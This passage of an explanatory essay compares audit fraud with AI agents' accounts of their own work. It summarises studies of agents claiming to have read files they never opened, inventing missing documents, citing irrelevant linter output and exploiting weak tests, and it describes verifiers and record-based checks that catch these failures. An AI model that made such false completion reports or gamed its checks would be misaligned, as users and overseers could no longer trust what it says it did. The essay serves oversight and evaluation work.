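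This is a reasonable defence, but the small number of restatements is less reassuring than it seems. PCAOB inspectors have only the documents the auditor kept and what the company has published, with no direct access to the company's managers or books. If an auditor never tested a report, an inspector reading the audit file often cannot tell whether the report was false. A forged bank letter might look as convincing to the inspector as it did to the auditor.

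Inspectors also depend on records supplied by the party they are checking, but they can still catch some false claims about the audit work. In two of 22 BDO audits, inspectors found that the firm's published audit report described procedures the firm had not performed.

The famous frauds are even less representative than inspected audits. Suppose that writing directly to banks stops 95 of every 100 attempts to invent a bank balance. The five that succeed may grow for years and become scandals, while the other 95 end with a corrected figure, a resignation or a manager who decides not to try. Someone who studied only the scandals would see confirmations fail every time. The famous cases also exclude frauds that nobody has discovered, so they cannot provide a failure rate for confirmations.

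## What studies find when AI agents report on their own work

Audit inspectors can catch some false claims by comparing a firm's report with its files, and researchers can check an AI agent's report in much the same way. The software that runs an agent usually keeps a transcript of every command the agent gave and every result it received. If the agent reports work that is not in the transcript, it has made a false completion claim, meaning it said it did or achieved something that it did not.

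Five studies from December 2025 to November 2026 compared agents' accounts of their work with transcripts, task outcomes, or what developers said when they saw the result. All five found many false claims, but their estimates of how often agents make them differ widely.

### Three kinds of false report

Agents sometimes report actions they never took. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review 240 files of mathematical proofs. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one file but told the user it had read all 240 in full.

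Other agents invent the evidence. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked agents to download and analyse documents that did not exist online. Some agents wrote the documents themselves, including medical records and policy reports, saved them under the requested filenames and analysed them as if they had downloaded them. A user who looked in the folder would have found the expected file, much as Satyam's auditors found deposit receipts for money that the banks did not hold.

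An agent can also cite real evidence that does not support its claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a program that scans code for errors and untidy formatting. The agent filtered the output to leave only the summary: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean." The summary showed only that the linter had run and changed nothing. The linter can print the same line when it has found problems, and a later check found a formatting error.

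Misused evidence of this sort is the hardest to catch. A missing action leaves a gap in the transcript, and an invented file has no outside source, but the linter line came from the right program, run on the right files at the right time. Auditors would call it reliable but not relevant to the claim. To notice that, a reviewer would have to know what the line means.

### Reviews that agents did not finish

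Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a test made up of five reviews of 100 to 519 files each. Three reviews cover code, such as a security audit of a billing service, and two cover documents (the proofs and a software team's list of pending work). The researchers ran twelve models on each review 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, worked in their developers' own coding programs, as they would for a customer.

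The researchers used a program, rather than a model's judgment, to measure how much an agent had read. The program counted a file as opened if the agent had received at least one line found only in that file. Under this generous rule, one GPT-5.6 run counted as complete because the agent had seen part of each of the 240 proofs, although it had seen only 57% of the lines. If any files remained unopened, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's report with the list of those files and judged whether the agent had admitted not opening them.

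Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). They falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues count both the false claims and the failures to mention the gap as misleading. By this measure, agents misled the user in 80.4% of the unfinished reviews, or 54.6% of all runs. Each task fitted within the amount of text the commercial models can process at once, so that limit does not explain why they left files unopened.

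The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed more (77%), but their users knew that part of the work remained.

In a second experiment, six models had to either do all the work themselves or give part of it to subagents, which are agents that the main agent directs. With subagents, the number of unfinished reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of those that misled the user rose from 81% to 94%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation does not make agents more honest. That is fair, but the total number of misleading reports still fell from 276 to 183 because more agents finished the work. A user would therefore be less likely to receive a misleading report with subagents.

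These rates probably overstate how often agents mislead users about easier work. The researchers chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The researchers share the files only with vetted organisations to keep the files out of future models' training data, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test.

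### Tasks that agents could not complete

An agent in OverclaimBench could have avoided a false report by doing the work. Guo and colleagues removed that option by breaking tools or withholding files, so that an honest report had to mention a failure. They tested 11 models available in 2025 on 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and used GPT-5 to judge the agents' final answers.

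| Obstacle | What counted against the agent | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answers without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | GPT-4.1 27.5%, Kimi-k2 97.5% |
| The file does not contain the answer | Answers without saying so | 76% | Llama 3.1 55%, Kimi-k2 90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the other file without saying so | 54% | Llama 3.1 2.5%, GLM-4.5 90% |
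| There is no download tool | Does not mention that the download failed | 72% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 30%, Llama 3.1 and one DeepSeek model 97.5% |
| The document does not exist online | Does not mention that the download failed | about 60% | GPT-5 0%, one DeepSeek model 82.5% |

Agents invented the missing file without saying so in about 45% of tasks where the document didn't exist and 22% of tasks where they had no download tool. The judge was lenient, counting an agent as honest if its answer or the file itself contained any hint that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 often invented files too, but labelled them as synthetic.

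The transcripts suggest that the agents had often noticed the problem. In one medical task, an agent searched for a drug's dose and recorded "Dose found: None." It then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

The wording of the request greatly affected how often the models made false reports. Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which leaves little room to report a failure. When the researchers dropped this requirement for three of the worst models, the rates of false reports fell from between 88% and 95% to between 48% and 73%. Telling the same models not to guess and to report any problems lowered their rates from between 64% and 83% to between 25% and 50%.

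The study measures what agents do when they are stuck, but not how often they get stuck in ordinary use. Newer models have replaced most of those it tested. Guo and colleagues call the behaviour deception, although they measure only whether an agent's report matches what happened, not whether the agent intended to mislead.

### Reports from real coding work

Yang and colleagues, at Peking University and Microsoft, studied coding agents working for real developers. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers had agreed to share, and found 435 usable work reports. They checked the claims in each report against the transcript up to that point, and counted a claim as unfaithful if the transcript contradicted it or if it went beyond what the transcript established. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and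 57 contained three or more.

To find out what goes wrong, the researchers also sorted 339 unfaithful claims that agents had admitted or corrected after a user challenged them. They found four categories, and a few claims fell into more than one:

- **Overstated success (69%).** One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done." It had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the work the user wanted updated had not changed.
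- **Misreported observations (13%).** The linter case belongs here. Another agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when it had grown to 10.
- **Faulty technical explanations (12%).** An agent blamed silent audio on one component, although nothing it had observed singled out that component.
- **Misattributed evidence (8%).** An agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" on a live service. The health check had passed, but for an older version without the fix.

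Most of these agents had done real work but overstated its results. Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it had changed. Such overstatement is very different from the invented files in Guo and colleagues' tests, and is probably closer to what developers ordinarily see. But every claim came from a case in which a user noticed the problem and the agent conceded it, so the list may omit problems that users find hard to notice.

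Fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median agent time was 5.6 minutes.

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare the claims in a report with the transcript. In a test on 2,356 claims from the sampled reports, it caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of its alarms were correct. These rates work out to 421 unfaithful claims caught, 63 missed and 42 false alarms. When the researchers gave the same model the same records and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 289 and raised 78 false alarms.

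Some of the false alarms are debatable. In one report, an agent claimed that installing some software packages had created a particular file. The transcript showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded, but the agent did not check for the file afterwards. The detector flagged the claim, while the human annotators accepted it as a normal result of the installation. An auditor might agree with the detector. The score also depends on the annotators' judgment. One author labelled the claims and another verified them, and the researchers acknowledge that the detector may share some of the annotators' errors.

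### What developers noticed

A much larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), provides less direct evidence. It used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Of the 16,118 such episodes of "misalignment" it found, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. Typically, an agent said that a feature worked or an upload had succeeded, and the developer replied that this was wrong.

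The 22.58% is a share of episodes, not sessions, and amounts to about 3,640 episodes. Even if each had occurred in a different session, they would have affected fewer than 18% of the sessions.

Human reviewers checked 200 of the episodes and judged 93% genuine, so most of the recorded complaints are probably real. The more serious gap is false reports that drew no complaint in the logs. A developer who believes a false report does not object to it, and one who quietly fixes the problem may not mention it. Yang and colleagues read the records whether or not anyone had complained, which is one reason they found false claims in a larger share of their sample.

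Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of misalignment per message from the developer fell over the same period, so the growing share does not show that false reports became more common. Agents may have improved faster at writing code than at describing it.

The two studies of coding work overlap, so they corroborate each other less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues began their search for admitted false claims with cases that Tang and colleagues had already labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. Yang and colleagues sampled the 435 reports separately, but SWE-chat is also one of Tang and colleagues' two sources. Both studies therefore rely on developers who publish their sessions, and neither covers work inside companies that keep their code private.

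### What the developers of the models disclose

AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Smyth and colleagues cite several recent cards to show that companies now check whether their models falsely claim to have completed tasks. They report that Anthropic scores such claims in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Smyth and colleagues quote no rates from the cards, so readers can't use their account to compare the companies' measurements with those of outside researchers.

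Anthropic has also disclosed that its Mythos 5.1 model is less honest than other recent Claude models under pressure, meaning when it is instructed to assert something it knows to be false. The agents in OverclaimBench had no such instructions, so this finding concerns a related weakness rather than false work reports themselves.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Guo and colleagues credit similar measures for GPT-5's perfect record on tasks involving nonexistent documents. Yet GPT-5 hid the failure in 62.5% of the tasks with a broken reading tool, and the three GPT-5.6 models later misled the user in 93.6% of their unfinished reviews. Perhaps the training taught these models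 to recognise certain impossible tasks, which would be of little help with a review that is possible but tedious.

### Why the studies disagree on frequency

The rate at which agents claim success on failed tasks can vary more than tenfold between types of task within a single study. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program had checked the actual state of the database after each task. An airline agent, for example, might promise a customer a $686 refund that was not in the database. Among failed tasks, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of the airline and retail cases but only 3% of the telecom cases.

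In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently, for example by looking at the phone. Advani suggests this may have discouraged false claims, but warns that only one set of tasks allowed such checks and that it also differed from the others in other ways. In another set of tasks, agents used apps for shopping, music and payments, and made false claims in 75.8% of failures. The models in those tasks were older, and Advani had excluded agents that always reported success and those that stopped without reporting anything.

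The studies also calculate their percentages from different totals.

| Study | Cases in the total | Share with a false or misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Long reviews that the agent left unfinished | 80% |
| Guo and colleagues | Tasks with a broken file-reading tool | 62.5% |
| Advani | Failed airline and retail tasks | 45% to 48% |
| Yang and colleagues | All sampled reports on coding work | 37% |
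| Tang and colleagues | Episodes in which a developer objected | 23% |

Most of these totals include only cases in which something had already gone wrong. In Advani's customer-service data, agents completed 82% of the tasks, so only 6% of all conversations contained a false claim of success. Yang and colleagues' figure comes closest to the chance that an ordinary report contains a false claim, but a report with twenty true claims and one wrong number counts as unfaithful. About 21% of the individual claims in their detector test were unfaithful.

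The ranking of the models can reverse depending on what counts as misleading. In OverclaimBench, Grok 4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 10% of its unfinished runs, the lowest rate of any model, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 59%. But Grok usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete. If silence counts as misleading, Grok's rate rises to 76%, while Opus 5's stays at 59% and becomes the lowest of the twelve models. Counting silence seems right here, since the researchers had asked the agents to explain what they had covered, and a user would assume that an unmentioned file had been read.

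The studies also define false claims differently. Smyth and colleagues check whether the agent did the work it reported, even if the result was poor, while Advani checks whether the task succeeded. An agent that issued a refund but overlooked the customer's second request could therefore count as making a false claim in Advani's study, if its last message sounded confident enough. Advani identified such messages by searching for phrases like "successfully" or "all set." Human readers agreed with 91.5% of the resulting labels in a sample of 200, which suggests this problem is limited.

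Advani asked five models to read the conversations and tell false successes from real ones. The best scored 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even though some of the judges had the full task requirements. The judges tended to believe agents that sounded confident at the end. A study that relied on such judges would miss many false reports.

Smyth and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving their judge the list of unopened files. The judge assessed each unfinished review eight times and reached the same verdict every time in 91% of cases. It was therefore consistent, but human readers might have reached different verdicts. Guo and colleagues' judge also had a fairly simple job, because the researchers knew what had gone wrong and the judge mainly had to check whether the agent had mentioned it. But their judge was GPT-5, one of the models under test. When Advani gave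 GPT-5 the sample of 200 to label, it agreed with the human readers 83.5% of the time, less often than the phrase search did.

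## Checking an AI agent's work against records it cannot change

In Advani's study, the judges swayed by confident-sounding agents were reading conversations in which the agent had written one side. A reviewer can do better by treating an agent's report as a careful auditor treats a cash balance. The reviewer identifies each claim the agent makes, finds the system of record for it, makes sure the agent could not have written the relevant entry, and reads that entry without the agent's help.

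Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call an agent's work verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can show whether it succeeded, followed the rules and had important side effects. In the research they reviewed, which runs up to August 2026, the evidence that agents can now act in more places is much better than the evidence that anyone can verify what they did there.

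### Turning a report into claims

Suppose an online shop has overcharged 400 customers and asks an AI agent to refund $80 to each of them. The agent can use the shop's customer database, email system and account with a payment processor, the firm that moves the money. The agent reports: "All 400 refunds are complete and every customer has been notified."

This sentence implies that 400 different customers got their money back, that each received $80, and that each was sent a message. The processor's ledger is the authoritative record of the refunds, and the email provider's delivery records are the best source for the messages. "Complete" is too vague to check, because it could mean that the agent requested the refunds, that the processor accepted the requests, or that the money reached the customers. The reviewer should test the last of these, because that is what the shop cares about.

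Agents could make this step easier by writing more precise reports. Yang and colleagues propose that an agent claiming success should state which version of the work the claim concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and anything still unverified. In the refund case, an agent might write, "The processor had accepted 400 requests by 5 p.m. I have not checked whether the refunds settled." *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) adds that the agent should identify who writes the supporting records. This matters because an agent that needs a person's approval is often the one that records it.

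The reviewer needs a second list, taken from the original request, because an agent can leave an awkward part of the task out of its report. In this example, it is the shop's own list of overcharged customers, made before the agent started work.

A reviewer with little time should probably start by checking claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the records of their work building and improving other agents. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, and an agent that admits one failure can still hide another.

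### Who can change the evidence

Write access is the ability to create or change entries in a system. The table ranks common types of evidence by how much of each type the agent can create or change, from most to least.

| Evidence | What the agent can change | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | Everything | What the agent claims |
| A screenshot the agent took | Which page to capture, when, and perhaps the image file | How one page looked at one moment, if the image is genuine |
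| A log the agent wrote | Every entry, and what to leave out | Where to look next |
| Tests the agent can edit | The code and the tests | That the code passes the tests in their present form |
| A test run from protected settings | The code, but not the tests or the reported result | That the code passes tests outside the agent's control |
| The payment processor's ledger | It can request refunds but cannot edit the entries | Which refunds settled, for how much and to whom |
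| A reply from an affected customer | Nothing, if the reviewer contacts the customer independently | Whether that customer received the money |

The transcript that the agent's software records automatically is better evidence than a log the agent wrote, provided the agent cannot edit the transcript. But the transcript mainly shows what the agent did, and an action can be completed without having the intended effect. *AgentSWE* notes that a "completed" entry in its own effect logs does not show that the files reached the intended state. Zhu and Cai similarly warn that when one agent hands a task to another, a "completed" status does not establish that the result is what the person wanted.

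Tests need protection for a similar reason. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test may pass even though the task is unsolved if it runs in an environment the agent can modify. If the agent wrote the tests, protecting them is not enough, because they may reflect its mistaken assumptions about what the code should do.

Customers' replies are the most independent evidence, but the ledger is a better way to check all 400, because customers may overlook a refund or ignore the reviewer's message, and each reply covers only one person. Replies from a few customers can still reveal a mistake that the ledger would not, such as a refund to a card the customer no longer uses.

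The reviewer should ask the administrator who set up the agent's accounts, not the agent, what the agent can change. The agent may have wider access than anyone intended, for instance if it shares a login with other programs or can run an administrator's script. It should not have the reviewer's credentials.

The reviewer then signs in to the processor with a separate read-only account, at an address that did not come from the agent. An export or link supplied by the agent has the same weakness as a login supplied by an audit client. If possible, the reviewer should read the ledger after the agent has stopped work, so the agent cannot make more payments between the check and the decision to accept the job.

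### A customer database that repeats the claim

After each refund request, the agent in this example also marks the customer as "refunded" in the shop's database. A reviewer who searches the database will find 400 refunded customers, as the agent reported. These entries are not evidence that anyone received money, because the agent wrote all of them. That is true even though the database belongs to the shop, runs on a different system from the agent and may require the reviewer's own password. Any chart or monthly report that draws on the database will repeat the agent's number. Wirecard's trustee was a similar source if, as the main prosecution witness says, its figures came from Wirecard.

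The same database can be good evidence for a different claim. If the shop had asked the agent to correct 400 addresses in it, the database would be the right place to check whether the addresses had changed, even though the agent made the changes. To check whether the new addresses were correct, the reviewer would need something the agent had not written, such as the customers' letters.

Automated verifiers make this mistake too. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which an agent had to recover a damaged database. Their verifier compared the recovered contents with the agent's own repaired copy, found that they matched, and passed the attempt even though it had failed. The verifier made the same error when the researchers ran it with a different model. Adding a second model as a critic therefore may not help. Zhu and Cai argue that a critic that sees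 the same misleading context as the agent is not an external verifier.

### Comparing the refunds in both directions

The agent reported 400 refunds of $80 each, or $32,000. The processor's ledger shows 391 settled refunds, worth $31,280. The difference is $720, and a reviewer who compared only the totals would conclude that nine customers were still waiting for their refunds.

To test the agent's claim, the reviewer looks for a settled refund for each of the 400 names on the shop's list. The reviewer finds that 388 customers were paid and 12 were not. The 12 are owed $960, which is $240 more than the gap between the totals.

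The reviewer then works in the other direction, from the ledger to the report. Each of the 391 settled refunds should match a different customer on the list. Of these, 388 do, but the other three are second payments to customers who had already been refunded. These duplicates cost the shop $240 and hid part of the $960 it still owed. An agent could cause them without intending to deceive anyone, for example if a request timed out, the agent retried it, and both requests went through.

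If the agent had paid 12 customers twice and 12 others nothing, the ledger would still have shown 400 refunds worth $32,000, and the totals would have matched exactly. As with Satyam's bank letters, the matching totals would have proved little.

A reviewer can find false claims by checking each claim in the agent's report against the record. Checking each entry in the record against the report reveals actions the agent did not report, and would also catch a refund to someone who was never on the list. But this second check covers only the records the reviewer searches. An agent with access to the database and the email system could have deleted a customer's file or sent the wrong message without leaving a trace in the processor's ledger. The reviewer therefore needs to look for unexpected changes in every system the agent could write to, including those the report does not mention.

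A log that only the agent writes cannot replace this search. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) relies on a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the audited party cannot show that nothing was left out. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the log since the agent signed it, but an action the agent never entered will still be missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes testing whether a log is complete by comparing it with a record the agent does not write.

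*Task-State Governance* (2026) builds a form of two-way comparison into a system for agents that operate ordinary apps by clicking and typing. A separate verifier, which does not see the agent's reasoning, examines fresh screenshots. It looks for visible evidence of the requested change, then checks that certain protected fields still have their old values. It also requires evidence that the agent made the change, because an agent may otherwise take credit for something that was already true, such as a refund that a staff member had issued the week before. The check on protected fields is narrower than a full search from record to report, since it can miss damage to a field that nobody listed.

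### Programs that check agents' work

A short script can match 400 payments to 400 names. Many agent tasks are harder to check because the evidence is scattered across files, databases and long transcripts, and some requirements call for judgment. Several research teams have built verifiers for these harder tasks.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, present Sauron, developed mainly at Scale AI. Sauron is instructed to treat the final state of files and databases as the source of truth, and to use the transcript for leads and for evidence of how the agent worked. In one task, a user asked an agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent said the report was updated. One of the 30 requirements was that the Amazon total in the report match the account data. Sauron found $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48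 in the data the agent had retrieved, so the requirement was not met.

Sauron checks the first model's reading of such evidence before relying on it. That model must state each finding and the exact place it came from. A separate component compares exact values mechanically against that source. If the finding involves interpretation, another model checks it using only the claim and the cited passage. Sauron accepts a verdict only when findings that have passed this check support it.

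The researchers tested Sauron on 100 runs by a personal-assistant agent, using 2,586 requirements that people had marked as met or unmet. They scored each verifier by F1, which combines the share of unmet requirements the verifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron scored 0.96 out of 1. The best existing verifier, Gandalf, which inspects the final state but not the transcript, scored 0.92. A verifier that read only the agent's final answer scored 0.65.

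A second test used 637 runs with a planted fault, each paired with a clean version. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. When the fault was a contradiction between what the agent claimed and the actual state, Gandalf flagged the clean runs more often than the faulty ones, even after the researchers gave it the full transcript. Access to both sources helped little because Gandalf did not reliably compare them. The planted faults may be easier to recognise than an agent's real mistakes, and all the runs in both tests came from one model, Claude Opus 4.8.

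Agent-as-a-Verifier, by Sun and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, defines success more carefully. One model uses the original request and information about the starting state to list the conditions for accepting the work. It does this without access to the agent's account, which prevents the agent from narrowing the goal, for instance to passing the tests it was given. Other models plan the checks, run them and review the results, and an ordinary program computes the verdict. The system separates evidence in the transcript from evidence in the delivered files and databases. If the only evidence for the final result is in the transcript, the verdict is "unverified."

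Sun and colleagues asked verifiers to pick the best of five recorded attempts at each of 89 computer tasks. The choice mattered in the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed the official tests and others had failed. Agent-as-a-Verifier chose a passing attempt in 30 of these, compared with 24 for a verifier that used the same model but read only the transcripts. Two of its six misses came from treating the agent's own final state as the standard of correctness. Two came from reading a requirement too literally, and in the other two it could not run the necessary checks.

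The verifier also rejected one program that had passed the official tests. The program was supposed to find a particular property of any small matrix (a grid of numbers). The official correctness tests had used only one matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which a rounding error made the answer wrong. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited the test instead of solving the task. The error could also be an ordinary programming mistake, although the agent had seen a similar failure in its own testing and delivered the code anyway.

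Veritas, by Zhang and colleagues, writes a checking program for a task before any agent attempts it. When a database and a transcript both contain evidence about a requirement, the program relies on the database, because an agent can write "the booking is canceled" without canceling anything. In one customer-service task, a checker written without Veritas's additional instructions accepted that an agent had verified a customer's identity because a date of birth appeared in the conversation. Veritas's checker rejected the run because the database contained no record of an identity check.

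The researchers measured how often the checkers agreed with official verdicts, using a score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With GLM-5.2 as the model, Veritas scored 0.787 on 58 customer-service tasks, and the best of seven general-purpose coding tools scored 0.726. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own Codex tool did better than Veritas on all three other sets of tasks the researchers could compare.

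Each team tested its own system, and the tasks and measures differed, so these results do not show which verifier is best, but they suggest that verifiers often err by being too strict. Veritas's checkers accepted only 45% of the known correct solutions to one set of computer tasks. Sauron disagreed with the human labels on 65 requirements, and in 48 of these it applied the requirement more strictly than people did. A strict verifier is safer than a lenient one, but somebody has to review the correct work it rejects, and if there is a lot of it, reviewers may start to dismiss the verifier's warnings.

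### Verifiers that accept a stated outcome

A verifier can inspect the right record and still reach the wrong verdict because someone has told it what to expect. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that could read an agent's full transcript, query databases and run code. The researchers first had each judge assess a run normally, then added a note claiming that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion.

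The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, an agent had moved 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted the records and found all 200, but failed the run anyway because it deferred to the expert. When the two Claude judges erred, they had usually found the right answer and then abandoned it. They did this more often in runs they had investigated for longer, so telling them to look harder might not help.

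In another case, the judge showed this bias and also relied on data the agent had created. The agent was supposed to analyse a company database of about 300,000 employees, but it created its own tables with 12 rows and analysed those. When the judge was given no note, it counted the real records and rated the work 25% complete. When it was given a note saying that the work met every requirement, it counted the agent's 12 rows, checked no further, and rated the work 95% complete. It had noticed that the agent seemed to have made up the data, but called this a minor concern.

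The best remedy the researchers tried was a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews. With this instruction, the note overturned 5% of the correct verdicts of one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, down from 18%. But the note also corrected fewer of that judge's wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%.

Brown and colleagues tested notes from a supposed expert. A judge might trust an agent's own claim to have finished less than such a note. Placing the note in the middle of the transcript also roughly halved its effect. Still, it seems sensible for a verifier to read the request and the records first, then treat the agent's claims as statements to test. Human reviewers could follow the same order.

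### What the records cannot settle

Some goals have no authoritative record. If the shop asks an agent to write a fair summary of customers' complaints, the summary can be checked against the complaints for misquotation, but no record specifies how much emphasis each complaint should get. A person has to read the complaints and judge. *Record Sufficiency* attributes to Zhao and colleagues a scheme in which a claim can be supported, contradicted or undecidable. Veritas's instructions similarly require it to mark a requirement as unchecked if no available evidence bears on it. This is better than inventing a substitute test, which might measure the wrong thing precisely.

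Reviewers also have difficulty showing that an agent did not do something. A reviewer can search the email provider's records for messages to outsiders, but finding none does not rule out messages sent through accounts or channels the search did not cover. Laws that require logging only partly solve this problem. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically. Such a log may still omit something the agent did through another system.

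Records can also lag behind events. A refund may take several days to settle, so a reviewer who opened the ledger an hour after the agent finished might find hundreds of refunds still pending. Counting them as failures could lead the shop to pay customers twice, while counting them as successes would hide any that the customer's bank later returned. The reviewer should list them separately and check again after the normal settlement period. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) similarly counts unresolved outcomes in their own category. It uses a separate program to replay the agent's actions and the service's state, including effects that arrive late. However, the two programs share one written specification, so a mistake in it could cause the same error in both.

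Checking also exposes more people's information to more readers. A reviewer who can see the processor's whole ledger may learn what customers bought and which cards they used. For the refund check, the reviewer needs only a customer number, an amount, a date and a status, so the shop could limit the reviewer's account to those fields. Contacting customers creates another problem, because a message about an unexpected refund looks much like a scam.

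Matching every refund by script costs almost nothing and is much safer than checking a small sample. A reviewer who looked up 20 of the 400 customers at random would have a 54% chance of missing all 12 who were unpaid. AI verifiers cost more. Sauron's main test came to about $3 per run. Sun and colleagues' verifier needed tens of minutes to check each attempt, although each had taken only about three minutes and two cents to produce. An agent that could use the verifier while working completed 73 of 87 computer tasks instead of 63, but took roughly ten times as long. Whether an AI verifier is worthwhile depends on how much harm an undetected mistake could do.

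## Whether lessons from fraud apply to AI agents that make mistakes

At Equity Funding, Parmalat, Satyam and Peregrine, people knew what evidence auditors would ask for and forged it. An agent that misreads a program's output and reports that all is well has no plan to deceive. Yang and colleagues sorted admitted false claims and found that most overstated the results of real work. If most false reports are honest mistakes, a reviewer can often find them by reading the agent's own log. Treating every agent as a forger would then waste time and money on a threat that is mostly absent.

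The AICPA (2024) made a similar argument about audits in its comments on the draft of the revised fraud standard. It objected that one paragraph seemed to require the same steps for every suspected fraud, including trivial ones. It called this "onerous and unnecessary" and warned that it could draw auditors' attention away from higher risks. Someone reviewing an agent's code faces the same trade-off, because authenticating a log leaves less time for reading the code.

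### Error and fraud in auditing standards

Auditing standards separate fraud from error by intent, and the FRC's British version of the fraud standard adds that fraud involves deception. The wrong figure may be identical in both cases, but the records around it usually differ. Suppose a clerk types $9,100 instead of $1,900. The invoice still shows $1,900, because the clerk had no reason to change it, and an auditor who compares the two will find the mistake. Someone who inflated the figure on purpose would probably replace the invoice as well.

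The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the American standard on fraud, warns that procedures that detect errors may not detect fraud. But auditors seldom know in advance which one they face. The standard gives examples of warning signs, such as a missing contract or two ledgers that disagree, and notes that each can have an innocent cause. It tells auditors not to assume that managers are either honest or dishonest.

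Auditors add procedures where they identify a risk of fraud. They might count inventory without warning, or open boxes and look for hollow spaces in the middle of a stack. Doing this at every warehouse would be wasteful, so the AICPA's objection supports matching the amount of checking to the risk. But it doesn't show that an auditor should trust the company's records whenever fraud seems unlikely.

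### How much a clean log is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows when an agent's own log is useful. Suppose, for illustration, that agents report 10,000 tasks as complete, that 10% of these reports are false, and that 95% of the true reports come with a clean log, meaning one that shows no problem. Then 8,550 of the 9,000 true reports have clean logs. The log's usefulness depends on how many of the 1,000 false reports also have clean logs.

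Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 agent reports are false, and 95% of the accurate reports have logs that look clean. If all the false reports are honest errors, the logs might reveal the problem in 80% of them. That would leave 200 false reports among the 8,750 with clean logs, so a clean log would lower the chance that a report is false from 10% to about 2.3%. If the agents instead invent logs to match their false reports, and 95% of those logs look clean, the chance stays at 10%.

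| Evidence the reviewer checks | False reports that pass | True reports that pass | Chance that a passing report is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's log, all false reports are honest errors | 200 | 8,550 | 2.3% |
| Agent's log, half are errors and half have invented logs | 575 | 8,550 | 6.3% |
| Agent's log, all false reports have invented logs | 950 | 8,550 | 10% |
| Outside record that matches 1% of false reports | 10 | 8,550 | 0.1% |

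The outside record in the last row could be a payment processor's ledger, which might occasionally match a false report by coincidence.

The objection is strong if invented logs are rare. If only one false report in ten comes with an invented log, a clean log still cuts the chance that a report is false to about 3.1%. But it is hard to verify that invented logs are rare from the mistakes reviewers catch. When half of false reports have invented logs, 475 of the 575 false reports that pass are of that kind. Reviewers who relied on the logs would catch mostly honest errors and might conclude that agents hardly ever invent anything. Yang and colleagues' list of admitted false claims may have a similar bias.

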